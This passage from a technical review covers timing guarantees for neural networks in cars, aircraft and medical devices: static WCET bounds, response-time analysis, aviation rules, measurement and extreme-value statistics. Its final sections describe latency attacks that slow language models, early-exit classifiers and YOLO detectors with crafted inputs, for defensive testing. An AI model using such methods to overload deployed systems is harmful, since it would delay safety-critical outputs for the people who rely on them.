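| XOR, 9 connections | TensorFlow Lite | 0.027 ms | 15.10 ms |
| XOR, 9 connections | Keras2C | 0.0023 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Model car, 24,320 connections | TensorFlow Lite | 0.096 ms | 2.27 ms |
| Model car, 24,320 connections | Keras2C | 0.98 ms | 1.40 ms |

TensorFlow Lite's longest run was longer for the tiny network than for the large one, so the delay probably came from the surrounding software, not the network. Keras2C's longest run was shorter than TensorFlow Lite's in every case, but its average run was ten times as long for the car's network. These are measurements, so they do not prove an upper bound for either program.

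To prove an upper bound, Pearce and colleagues used Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis. One of its caches stores whole functions, which makes it easier to tell when instructions might be missing from the cache. The network steers a one-tenth-scale racing car round a track and has to deliver a command every 100 ms. With the processor at 50 MHz, the analysis gave an upper bound of 82.83 ms for running the network, which leaves about 17 ms for reading the sensor and for any waiting.

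That figure depends on fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as whole numbers with a fixed scale. With floating-point numbers, the bound was 3,235 ms, 39 times as long, and Pearce and colleagues could no longer guarantee the deadline. Even with fixed-point arithmetic, the bound for LeNet-5, an image classifier with only 60,000 weights, was 752 ms.

A bound of this kind should still hold after retraining that changes only the values of the weights. The analysis of a fixed network does not depend on those values, and fixed-point numbers have no subnormal range that could slow the arithmetic down. The team has to repeat the analysis if it changes a layer or compiles the program into different instructions.

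### What the data cache costs

Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, in *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device* (2025), analysed a larger network on the same type of processor. The network, NSNet2, has about 3 million weights and removes background noise from speech. The bound was 64.4 million cycles, while a measured run took 28.6 million. The true worst case lies between these two figures, so the bound is at most about 2.25 times the true worst case.

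Most of the gap comes from the data cache. The analyser could not determine the address of any of 1.7 million data accesses, so it counted none of them as hits. These accesses make up 36.5 million of the 64.4 million cycles. The instruction cache contributes only about 6,400 cycles.

The figures that Cerioli and colleagues report do not support their claim that the analysis guarantees the deadline. At the processor's 80 MHz, the bound is 0.8 seconds for one short frame of sound. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, a new frame would arrive about every 16 ms. The chip would have to be about 50 times faster to guarantee that deadline, and even the measured run took 0.36 seconds. The analysis found a bound for a network of this size, but the bound would have to be below the deadline to be useful.

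### Code for aircraft

ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, developed a code generator called ACETONE with Airbus and the University of Toulouse. It turns a trained feed-forward network into C code that gives the same results and can be analysed for timing with a tool called OTAWA (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, *ACETONE*, 2022). The code must also be traceable, so that an assessor can follow each part back to the description of the network.

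Predictable code can also be fast. Most of the work in a network is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and fast libraries split these into blocks that fit into the cache. In *A Predictable SIMD Library for GEMM Routines*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2024) describe a library that chooses the blocks so that the number of cache misses is known in advance. It lost only 2.54% of performance on average. Their conference slides say that the code requests no memory while it runs and that the compiler does not optimise it, which are two of the rules they followed. This design should make a static bound easier to derive, but the work does not yet provide one.

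ACETONE originally used a single core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, March 2026) extended it to several. The generator assigns each layer to a core in advance, and a layer starts only when the results of all the layers it depends on have arrived. Wherever cores have to wait for each other, the bound uses the latest possible finish. For example, if two branches of a network run on separate cores with bounds of 6 and 9 ms, and the transfer between cores takes up to 1 ms, the pair needs at most 10 ms, instead of 15 ms on one core.

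For a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with parallel branches, using four cores instead of one reduced the bound from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, or by 8%. The bound fell by 46% in the part with parallel branches, but two convolutional layers before that part account for 83% of the single-core total. The generator assigns each whole layer to one core, so it could not speed up these two.

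The bound has two weaknesses. OTAWA has no model of the chip used in the tests, a Texas Instruments Keystone II, so the team calculated the bounds for a different ARM chip. The 26.8 billion cycles therefore cannot be compared with the 2.2 billion measured on the Keystone. The analysis also leaves out interference between cores, which the team covers with a safety margin. On the Keystone, loading the input took 3.4 times as long with four cores running as with one, and one convolution took 21% longer. A margin would have to cover the worst such slowdown, which the tests may not have shown.

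Even at a billion cycles per second, 26.8 billion cycles take almost 27 seconds. The invented car has a deadline of 50 ms, so this method works for it only with a far smaller network or a far faster chip that is still predictable.

### Scheduling memory transfers in advance

Another approach is to build a chip whose cores cannot interfere with each other. Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker designed one around RISC-V, a freely available instruction set (*Work-in-Progress*, 2024). Its 16 worker cores are vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Each has a local memory that no other worker core can reach. A separate management core copies weights and results between the local memories and main memory, following a timetable that the compiler calculates in advance.

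Suppose copying a block of weights takes at most 2 ms and processing it takes at most 3 ms. While a core processes one block, the management core can copy the next. Ten blocks then take 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 ms. If a copy arrives early, the core still waits for the scheduled start, so the early arrival cannot change the order of later transfers. Main memory's response time varies, so the timetable has to reserve the longest possible time for each transfer.

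By 2025, Kirschner and colleagues had built versions of the design with 2 to 16 cores on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They multiplied two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices 100 times on each version. The eight-core version was the fastest at its highest clock speed, taking 4.33 seconds. The 16-core version had to run at a lower clock speed and took 4.65 seconds. Times varied very little between runs, and this variation came from main memory.

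The experiment supports the claim that the design is predictable, but it does not yet provide a WCET bound for a network. Kirschner and colleagues placed the matrix program on the chip by hand and left the compiler for whole networks to future work. The prototype is also slow. At the eight-core version's rate, AlexNet's 724 million multiply-accumulates would take about 2.9 seconds.

### A cap for input-dependent networks

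The compiler can calculate such a timetable only if the flow of data is the same for every input. Kirschner and colleagues note that skipping zeros, for instance, would require additional assumptions. In general, if a network's amount of work depends on the input, the program must enforce a maximum, such as the limits on rounds and tokens described earlier.

In the braking example, the work that varies is the removal of duplicate boxes, which compares every pair. Without a cap, the loop limit is the largest number of boxes that the network can produce. If that number is 10,000, there are almost 50 million pairs, which take 250 ms at 5 nanoseconds each, so the bound would be safe but useless. With a cap of 2,000 boxes, there are 1,999,000 pairs, which take at most 10 ms. If the bound on the layers is 34 ms (again an invented figure), the total is 44 ms.

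The 30 ms for the layers in the earlier example was a typical time, but here the layer time must be an upper bound, and so must the 5 nanoseconds per comparison. The 34 ms must also include the time the program takes to pick out the 2,000 most confident boxes before comparing them.

The earlier formula for the detector's execution time, with 34 ms in place of 30 ms, gives the bound for any number of boxes. *Symbolic Computation of the Worst-Case Execution Time of a Program* (2017) presents a method for deriving such formulas automatically. With a formula, the team can try different caps without repeating the analysis. The program can also calculate from the actual number of boxes in each image how long the comparisons can take, before it starts them.

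A cap prevents late answers, but it may discard boxes that mark real objects. After the retraining described earlier, the network proposed 3,000 boxes, so the cap would remove the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. Many of these would be duplicates or false alarms. But a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van may have only low-confidence boxes, and the network is most likely to reach the cap at a crowded crossing. Engineers therefore have to test the network's accuracy with the cap in place and check, in crowded scenes, whether the cap ever leaves a real object without a box.

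A separate cap for each class of object changes which boxes the program may drop. If the program compares only boxes of the same class and there are ten classes, it can keep 630 boxes per class, or 6,300 in total, within the same 10 ms. Boxes for a long line of parked cars then cannot displace boxes for pedestrians. But if nearly all the boxes are for pedestrians, the program keeps only 630 of them, whereas the common cap would keep up to 2,000.

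### From execution time to response time

The 44 ms bound covers only execution time. In a real car, the processor may have to interrupt the network for more urgent work, such as reading messages from the data bus. Response-time analysis adds the time these interruptions take.

Suppose that a more urgent task *h* starts at most once every *T*h and runs for at most *C*h. During a period of length *R*, it can start at most *R*/*T*h times, rounded up to a whole number, which mathematicians write as ⌈*R*/*T*h⌉. Each start delays the network by up to *C*h. If *C* is the bound on the network's own execution time, the longest response time is the smallest *R* for which

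*R* = *C* + Σ ⌈*R*/*T*h⌉ · *C*h,

where the sum covers all the more urgent tasks. *R* appears on both sides because a longer response time leaves room for more interruptions, which lengthen it again. The usual way to solve the equation is to start with *R* = *C* and insert each result on the right-hand side until it stops changing.

In the braking example, *C* is 44 ms, and the more urgent work takes 1 ms every 10 ms. In 44 ms this work can start five times, at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 ms, so *R* rises to 49 ms. In 49 ms it can still start only five times, so *R* stays at 49 ms, just under the 50 ms deadline.

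The remaining 1 ms is easily lost. An interruption may push some of the network's data out of the cache, so the network has to fetch it again. If this adds 0.3 ms to each interruption, five of them bring the response time to 50.5 ms. The longer response time allows a sixth interruption, which raises it to 51.8 ms. A longer execution time can also use up the margin. The network can run for at most 45 ms without missing the deadline, so the cap cannot exceed 2,098 boxes.

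The formula also assumes that urgent work can interrupt the network at any moment and that less urgent work never delays it. This is often untrue on graphics processors, where a routine may have to finish once it has started. If a less urgent routine can block the chip for 2 ms, the engineer has to add this time to *C*. The added time allows a sixth interruption, which brings the response time to 52 ms, and the network misses its deadline.

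### What aviation rules ask about timing

Civil aviation has some of the most detailed rules on this subject. DO-178C, the 2011 standard for aircraft software (ED-12C in Europe), requires a source code review that covers worst-case execution timing for all but the less critical software. It also calls for tests on the target computer to find failures to meet time requirements. The standard does not prescribe a method for finding the worst case, so a developer may use static analysis, measurement or both, but must justify the choice.

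On a multi-core processor, a bound for one core in isolation is not enough. Under AMC 20-193, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the developer should identify the interference channels, the shared parts of the chip through which one core can delay another. The developer also has to show that measures against the interference work and that the software has enough time to finish when everything on the chip is running in its final configuration. A safety margin like the one in the ACETONE study would therefore need evidence for its size. The case would be easier to make for the RISC-V design, because its worker cores share no memory, although the developer would still have to examine the transfers from main memory.

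Neither document deals specifically with machine learning. EASA's concept paper for machine-learning applications, whose second issue dates from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Its most useful contribution on timing is to distinguish the trained model from the version that runs on board. The developer has to set requirements for the on-board version, assess what each conversion or optimisation changes, and verify the result on the target hardware. These steps would apply to a new compiled engine even if the weights were the same. The paper is guidance and does not replace the older rules on execution time.

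The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing a development standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aeronautical products that use machine learning. In March 2026, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues described ED-324 as "yet to be published". Unless it has been published since, an applicant in late 2026 still has to base the timing case on DO-178C and, if the software runs on several cores, also on AMC 20-193.

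## Measuring response time and estimating rare overruns

Most teams cannot prove an upper bound on the network's response time on the graphics processor they plan to use, so they run the network many times and measure how long it takes. These measurements show directly how often the network was late during the test. Any claim about rarer delays also needs statistical assumptions, which are easy to get wrong.

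### Where to start and stop the clock

For the invented car, the timer should start when an image arrives and stop when the planning software can read the list of objects, because the 50 ms deadline covers this interval. A timer around the network alone leaves out any waiting and image preparation. If the network runs on a GPU, the program also has to wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock.

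An external instrument can check the times that a program records for itself. For *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, Akul Swami and Nikhil Chougule had a program raise the voltage on a pin of a Jetson Orin Nano before each inference and lower it afterwards. A logic analyser, which records voltage changes, timed the pulses. In 35 runs of 100 inferences each, the two sets of times agreed to within the analyser's resolution.

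In three more runs, another program wrote heavily to the disk. The software logged all 100 inferences in each run, but the analyser recorded only 2 of the 200 voltage changes in the first run, 122 in the second and none in the third. Swami and Chougule did not find the cause, though in the third run it may have been the computer that stored the analyser's data. The logged times may well have been right, but the analyser could not confirm them under heavy disk load, when a check was most needed.

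Matching the two records also takes care. Each recording began with a long pulse that marked the start. At first this marker lasted 200 ms in the CPU tests, where inferences took about 80 to 250 ms, so the analysis treated slow inferences as markers and paired the wrong times. The summary figures looked normal despite these errors. Lengthening the marker to one second fixed the problem.

*Wire-Level Interrupt-to-Decision Latency of On-Sensor MLC versus Host Inference* (2026) started timing even earlier, at the signal wire of a motion sensor connected to a Jetson Orin Nano. Other traffic on the bus between sensor and board delayed the board's decision by 249 microseconds, or 78%. A timer that started once the data had arrived would probably have missed most of this delay. The researchers also published their rules for excluding trials before they collected any data, so that nobody could later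 dismiss slow trials as faulty. The rules removed 90 of 4,860 trials. Even this few exclusions can affect an estimate of rare overruns, because five late trials among them would amount to an overrun rate of about 1 in 1,000.

### Warm-up, clock speed and temperature

The first inference after a program starts is usually slow, because the software is still loading code and reserving memory. In Swami and Chougule's first GPU tests, it took 3.21 ms, while later inferences took about 1.22 ms. They then started every run with ten unmeasured inferences. Such a test is valid only if the car does the same, for example by processing a few dummy images before the braking function becomes active.

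Measuring tools can also slow a network down. Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) found in *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* that switching on a detailed profiler halved the number of images processed per second. They therefore measured speed with light tools first and used the profiler separately to look for causes. Their benchmark always kept the next batch of images ready, so the GPU never waited for input. This is a good way to find the highest throughput but a poor way to estimate the response time for a single camera image.

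Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, gives a thorough example of controlled timing, although the program tested is not a neural network but one that compares laser scans with a map to find a self-driving car's position. Takano reserved a processor core for the test, fixed its clock at 3.2 GHz, restarted the computer between three sessions and ran the inputs in random order. Takano also used a calibration job with a fixed amount of work to check the computer's speed, and discarded and repeated the measurements if the speed had changed by more than 10%.

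Such controls make comparisons between versions fair, but they can remove delays that will occur in service. If the car's computer slows down when it is hot, a slow run on a hot chip should stay in the data. A team therefore needs a second series of measurements with the car's own clock and cooling settings, at the highest permitted temperature, and long enough for the chip to warm up fully.

When Takano moved the C++ version of the program from the reserved core to an otherwise idle computer with ordinary Linux scheduling, its longest times fell by 1% to 23%, depending on the input, for unknown reasons.

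### Competing load

The test load should include everything that will run beside the network, at the highest rates expected in service. For the car, this means the planning software, data recording and any other networks on the same chip.

The load must compete for the resources the network uses. Martín and colleagues ran one network at the highest rate it could sustain alone and gradually sped up a second one beside it. On the A100, they could divide the processing blocks and memory between the two in hardware. This kept timeouts near zero for a medium-sized network, but a large one still had some when the second network ran fast. On Jetson boards, only processing blocks can be reserved, and only in software, so the networks still share memory. On the larger board, reserving blocks worked almost as well as the hardware partitions, even with four networks.

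GPU utilisation, the usual indicator of load, is a poor guide to spare capacity. On Jetson boards, Chakraborty and colleagues saw it reach 100% while the processing blocks and Tensor Cores often ran at only 15 to 30% of capacity. The delay frequently came from the CPU, which schedules the threads that give the GPU its work. A test that loads only the GPU can therefore miss a cause of overruns.

### Why a mean hides overruns

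Suppose the car's network takes 30 ms for 99 images out of 100 and 80 ms for the other one. The mean is 30.5 ms, far below the deadline, but at 20 images per second the network misses it every five seconds on average.

Measured times can vary widely even when the program has no branches. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten runs of a network on an NVIDIA GPU, using code with no "if" statements or variable loops. The mean was 24 ms, but the times ranged from 16 to 54 ms. The first layer's execution time, measured separately, varied by only about 1%.

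Easy inputs can also hide overruns. Takano replayed 22,416 scans from a drive through Istanbul, but the test map covered only a small part of the route, so the program had almost nothing to do on most scans. The C++ version exceeded its 100 ms limit on 284 scans, which is 1.3% of the total but 57% of the 501 scans on which the program did real matching. A braking network tested mainly on empty roads could have a similarly misleading overrun rate.

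A useful report gives the median, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the longest time, the number of overruns and the longest series of consecutive overruns. It should also state the number of runs, since the 99.9th percentile of 1,000 runs depends on one or two of them. Separate figures for each session and type of scene are also useful, because an average can hide a slow session. When Swami and Chougule put a light memory load on the board, one of the five runs settled at about 198 ms per inference, well above the usual mean of 171 ms, even though the average 99th percentile on the CPU fell from 220 to 209 ms.

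### An experiment with a medical-device deadline

In the April preprint *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) tested whether a network can keep giving the same answers while missing its deadlines. Swami ran MobileNetV2 on one Jetson Orin Nano Super, both on the GPU with TensorRT and 16-bit numbers and on the CPU with ONNX Runtime and 32-bit numbers. Both setups processed the same 500 pictures ten times per condition. Swami set the deadline at 100 ms, a representative figure for a device that needs ten outputs per second, not the requirement of a particular device.

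To check the outputs, Swami compared the probability that the network gave each class with the probability it gave that class for the same picture without load. An output counted as unstable if any probability changed by more than 0.05. The share of unstable outputs, which Swami calls the Safety-Threshold Exceedance Rate (STER), was zero across all 107,500 inferences.

On the GPU, the mean was about 10.6 ms and the 99th percentile 10.9 ms under every load. The CPU times were very different.

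| Load | Mean on CPU | 99th percentile on CPU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU at 25% | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU at 50% | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| CPU at 75% | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU at 100% | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| Combined | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The combined load consisted of 75% CPU load, half-full memory, four Bluetooth connections and disk writing. At 25% CPU load, the mean response time was a third of the deadline, but more than 1% of the outputs were late. The heaviest CPU load was not the slowest condition, so testing only at full load can miss the worst case.

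According to the preprint, the 75th-percentile response time under the combined load was already at the deadline, so about a quarter of the outputs were late. Swami's later article, *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (2026), understates the problem by saying that one inference in every hundred was slow enough to break the control loop.

Swami proposes that a device pass only if, under each load, the STER is no higher than a set maximum (zero in this experiment) and the 99th percentile is within the deadline. Both versions would have passed an accuracy test, since their classification accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In a 2025 draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for evidence of robustness under foreseeable conditions of use. Swami offers the joint test as a way to meet that request, but it is a personal proposal, not an FDA rule.

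The main finding is credible, because waiting for a busy processor delays a calculation without changing its result. But the acceptance test is too weak for a hard deadline, because it allows one output in 100 to be late, or one every ten seconds at ten outputs per second.

The evidence that the GPU is unaffected by other load is less convincing. The CPU and GPU versions used different software and number formats, and only the GPU times included preparing the picture. The preprint acknowledges that, because of these differences, the result cannot be credited to the GPU's separation alone, but the later article calls this separation the dominant factor. In Swami and Chougule's follow-up in May, a light memory load raised the GPU's 99th percentile from 1.28 to 1.61 ms, or 26%. An increase of 0.3 ms would have been hard to notice in April, when the measured time was more than 10 ms. It is also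 unclear why the mean CPU time without other load was 14.5 ms in April but 171 ms in May, since the network was the same and the boards were closely related.

Swami works for Varian Medical Systems, a maker of medical equipment, but did the study independently and is its only author. Swami submitted the preprint to *IEEE Embedded Systems Letters*.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose each image has the same probability *p* of an overrun, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no overrun in *n* images is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small *p* gives

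*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Martín and colleagues accepted a rate as sustainable after three batches of 1,000 inferences without a timeout. Those 3,000 inferences show only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would be late. To show that fewer than one in a million are late, the car's engineers need 3 million images without an overrun, or about 42 hours at 20 images per second. If one of *n* images is late, the upper limit on the overrun rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so they need 4.7 million images in total, or about 66 hours, with no second overrun.

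At 72,000 images an hour, a limit of one overrun per million images allows one every 14 hours on average. Life-critical functions have much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a typical range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for the probability of failure during a mission of one to ten hours. If every overrun counted as a failure, the car would need the following tests.

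| Overruns per hour, at most | Overruns per image, at most | Test time without an overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 342,000 years |

Even 10,000 computers testing in parallel would need 34 years for the last target. Testing faster than real time hardly helps, because at 30 ms per image the network could process only 33 images per second instead of 20, and the chip would run hotter than it does in the car.

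Engineers also cannot get around the problem by fixing each cause of failure and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell with each bug removed. For one program, the trend reached the required level only after the removal of 23 bugs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

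The requirement is less strict if an overrun matters only in an emergency. Suppose the car needs emergency braking once in 10,000 hours and crashes only if the network is late at that moment. A limit of 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour then allows one late output in 100,000 emergencies. The test would need 300,000 runs without an overrun, each using a separate emergency scene. Images from ordinary driving would not be suitable, because the network may be slower at a crowded crossing. Repeated images of the same scene would not be enough either, since 100 consecutive images of one crossing are far from 100 independent trials.

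### Extrapolating from the slowest runs

Probabilistic timing analysis tries to estimate delays rarer than any in the test. It uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate floods larger than any on record. The analyst chooses a high threshold *u* and studies only the runs that took longer. For a wide range of distributions, the time by which a run exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. If a share *ζ* of all runs exceeds *u*, the probability that a run takes longer than *x* is

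P(*T* > *x*) = *ζ* · [1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale *σ* describes how far the slow runs spread beyond the threshold, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly very long times become rare. The analyst estimates both from the measurements and then calculates the time that a run exceeds with a chosen probability *p*:

*x*ₚ = *u* + (*σ*/*ξ*) · [(*ζ*/*p*)^*ξ* − 1].

If *ξ* is negative, no run can take longer than *u* − *σ*/*ξ*. If *ξ* is zero, the tail falls off exponentially and the formula becomes *u* + *σ* ln(*ζ*/*p*). If *ξ* is positive, the tail has no upper limit and very long times are more likely.

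Suppose that 5% of the car's inferences take longer than 38 ms and that *σ* is 0.8 ms. The result depends heavily on *ξ*.

| Shape *ξ* | Exceeded once in a million | Exceeded once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 43.3 ms | 44.6 ms |
| 0 | 46.7 ms | 52.2 ms |
| +0.1 | 53.6 ms | 77.1 ms |

With 1,000 runs, only 50 lie above the threshold, and the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.14. That error is too large to distinguish the three rows, although only the first meets the 50 ms deadline at a probability of one in a billion. Some analysts assume that *ξ* is zero. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, a 2024 paper, warns that allowing only one type of distribution can produce unsafe estimates.

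The method also assumes that runs are independent and that test conditions stay constant and are at least as bad as those in service. Any of these assumptions may fail for a network on a shared chip. A chip slowed by heat delays many images in a row. Memory load can move a program into a slower mode, as it did in one of Swami and Chougule's five CPU runs. The choice of inputs matters too. The C++ version of Takano's program had a median time of 32 ms on one test input and 978 ms on another, so no number of runs on the first input would predict the time on the second. If a network's response time depends on its input, the test must therefore include inputs chosen to be slow.

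### The dispute over probabilistic bounds

The best argument for the method is that many teams have no alternative on their hardware. Measurements at least include the effects of the chip's caches and schedulers, even when the manufacturer has not documented how they work.

Daniel Kästner of AbsInt, which sells static analysis tools, objected to this reasoning on a system safety mailing list. He argued that engineers should choose a predictable processor and prove a bound instead of applying statistics to an unpredictable one (Kästner, 2015, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*). In the same discussion, Ian Broster of Rapita Systems, which sells timing tools, claimed that a reliable method can calculate the probability of exceeding the time limit, even when it is well below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

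Kästner's advice is sound for a small network, but the predictable processors described earlier are still too slow for large ones. Broster's claim is hard to accept for a GPU. At 20 images per second, a rate of 10⁻⁹ overruns per hour is about 10⁻¹⁴ per image, so an analysis based on a million runs would have to extrapolate by a factor of more than 10 million. The estimate would also not account for any cause of delay that never occurred during the test.

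Special hardware can address part of this objection. Some researchers use caches that choose at random which data to discard, so delays from an unlucky arrangement of data in memory appear in some test runs. With an ordinary cache, the test could miss these delays even if they occur in every run in service. Random caches do not help with delays caused by a rare input or a failing fan, and the method does not apply to ordinary GPUs.

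Statistical checks can show that the assumptions have failed. Takano fitted generalised Pareto distributions to series of 1,000 runs, each with a single input on the reserved core. The correlation between the times of nearby runs reached 0.74, whereas independent runs would have given about 0.03. One fit in 18 failed to match the measurements it came from. Takano therefore published no extrapolated values, even though one estimate looked plausible at only 6.5% above the longest measured time. Keeping only the slowest run from each group of neighbouring slow runs reduces the dependence but leaves fewer values to fit.

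Another option is to use a probability inequality that holds for any distribution, which avoids assuming a shape for the tail. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) develops this idea. The simplest inequalities are far too cautious. For a mean of 30 ms and a standard deviation of 2 ms, Chebyshev's inequality gives a limit of about 63 seconds for an overrun probability of one in a billion. Chebyshev's inequality also requires the true mean and standard deviation, so representative tests are still necessary.

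Extrapolation over a shorter distance is easier to defend. *Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a radar system that detects people's postures. Its designers set each time limit 5% above the 99.9th percentile. They then fitted the tail of 10,000 frames for each operating mode and estimated the time exceeded once in a million frames, only about a hundred times beyond the data. The fitted shape parameters were all slightly negative, between −0.12 and −0.08. The estimates were 0.4 to 1.3 ms above the time limits, so by the designers' own analysis the 5% margin was slightly too small for a one-in-a-million target. They describe their result as an empirical property of the tested recordings and do not claim to prove that longer times are impossible.

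For a GPU, a fitted distribution is therefore reasonable evidence for a soft deadline or a weakly-hard limit, if the runs pass the independence checks and the analyst doesn't extrapolate far beyond the data. A fitted distribution is not enough evidence that a life-critical function will miss its deadline less than once in a billion hours.

### After an internal change

A fitted distribution describes one version of a network on one type of hardware under the tested conditions. Retraining can change the number of candidate boxes, and rebuilding the compiled engine can change its routines, so the old values of *ζ*, *σ* and *ξ* may no longer apply. Adding the change in the median to the old estimate is not safe, because an update can slow down a few images while barely changing the median.

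Suppose an update adds 15 ms to the response time for one image in 100,000, raising it from 38 ms to 53 ms. A quick test with 10,000 images would have a 90% chance of missing the problem, and the new fit would look as good as the old one. On the road, the network would miss its deadline about once every 83 minutes. A new test with 3 million images should contain about 30 overruns, so the engineers have to repeat the full 42-hour test for the new version.

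## Searching for the slowest case

Ordinary test data rarely contain the slowest input a network can receive. If one image in 100 million overloads the invented car's detector, a test with 3 million images has only about a 3% chance of including one. Engineers can also search for such inputs by changing an ordinary image slightly, keeping the change if the network slows down, and repeating. Most of these methods come from security research on attacks that make a network respond too late, and a development team can use them to find the weakness before an attacker does.

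### Testing as a search

The search tries to find the input *x* with the longest execution time *T*(*x*) in a set *X* of permitted inputs. What the result means depends on *X*. To support a claim about ordinary driving, *X* should contain only scenes that can occur, so the search might vary the number of pedestrians, the light and the weather in a simulator. If the car also has to withstand an attacker, *X* should include deliberately altered images. Most published results are for altered inputs. They show how slow a network can become, but not how often that would happen in ordinary traffic.

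Measured time is a poor guide during the search because it varies from run to run, and this variation may hide the effect of a small change to the image. Testers therefore usually maximise a count that drives the time, such as the number of active neurons (those with non-zero activations), exits not taken, boxes kept or tokens produced. They then time the worst inputs on the real device. *DeepPerform* (2022) treats this as performance testing and notes that almost all earlier testing of neural networks checked only correctness. An older method, ILFO, needed many rounds of calculation for each test input, whereas DeepPerform trains a second network that produces a test input in a single pass.

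What to count depends on the hardware. The number of active neurons affects the time only if the chip or program skips zeros, which ordinary GPU routines generally don't. For systems that do, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that simple images based on uniform surfaces worked about as well as optimised ones and took a fraction of the computing time to produce. Any test of such a system should therefore include a few plain images.

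A search that finds nothing slow does not prove a bound, because it may have maximised the wrong quantity. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tried existing attacks, which aim at wrong answers, on networks with early exits. One attack cut the accuracy of a VGG-16 classifier from 89% to 10%, yet the network stopped slightly earlier than before, which would have suggested that its timing was safe. When the researchers targeted the exits instead, nearly all of them became useless. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, could not slow the layers of the detector YOLO by activating more neurons, since most were already active, but they slowed the detector by increasing the number of candidate boxes.

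The slowest time a search finds is only a lower limit on the worst case, but it can expose a mistake in a proof. If the proven bound is 44 ms and the search finds an input that takes 46 ms, the proof is wrong. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a worst-case time derived from ordinary inputs is unsafe once someone can use the input to control how much work the network does.

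### Language models, classifiers and early exits

*Sponge Examples* (2021) started this line of research. According to Gu and colleagues, its inputs often raised the energy use and delay of language models about thirtyfold, and one raised the response time of a real online translator from 1 ms to 6 seconds. Most of the effect on language models occurred because they processed and produced more tokens. The effect on image classifiers, which came from activating more neurons, was much weaker. A later study measured at most about 3% more energy and could not reproduce the original results.

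Inputs that make a network use more energy do not necessarily make it slower. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) studied spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses. Altered inputs raised the number of pulse-driven operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while at least 98% of the predictions stayed the same. The paper estimated energy use on Intel's Loihi chip by multiplying the operation count by a fixed energy per operation. These estimates are relevant to battery life but do not show that any output would be late.

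For networks with early exits, Hong and colleagues measured efficacy, a score close to 1 if most inputs leave very early and 0 if none do. Their altered images reduced efficacy by 90 to 100% in four networks. In one test they split a network between a small device and a remote server, so every missed exit also added a trip over the connection. The mean delay rose to about 11 ms, from 0.5 ms on one set of pictures (a 22-fold slowdown) and from 7.4 ms on the other (1.5-fold). The strongest results assume that the attacker knows the network completely. A single alteration applied to all images reduced efficacy by only 5 to 45%.

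None of this can push the network past its last exit, so an engineer who has based the deadline on the time to reach that exit, as in the earlier example, already has a defence that doesn't reduce accuracy. Another defence is to retrain the network on slow inputs, but Hong and colleagues found that this gave limited protection. In a later study of the language model BERT, retraining brought the average exit under attack back from layer 11.5 to about layer 6, its normal level, but accuracy on ordinary text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Retraining is worth considering only if the average time matters.

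### Detectors

Shapira and colleagues created a single pattern that they could add to any image in a video stream. It makes the detector produce thousands of false candidate boxes, which overload the step that removes duplicates. They tested three versions of YOLO on a laptop GPU (an NVIDIA Quadro T1000) and an Intel laptop processor. Inference took 45% longer, while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. In a separate video test, the rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second. A pattern of random colours did not cause this slowdown and even shortened duplicate removal, so random testing would again have missed the problem.

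The paper calls the worst-case running time factorial, but its own description implies that it is quadratic. If each round removes only one box, the comparisons add up to the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 given earlier.

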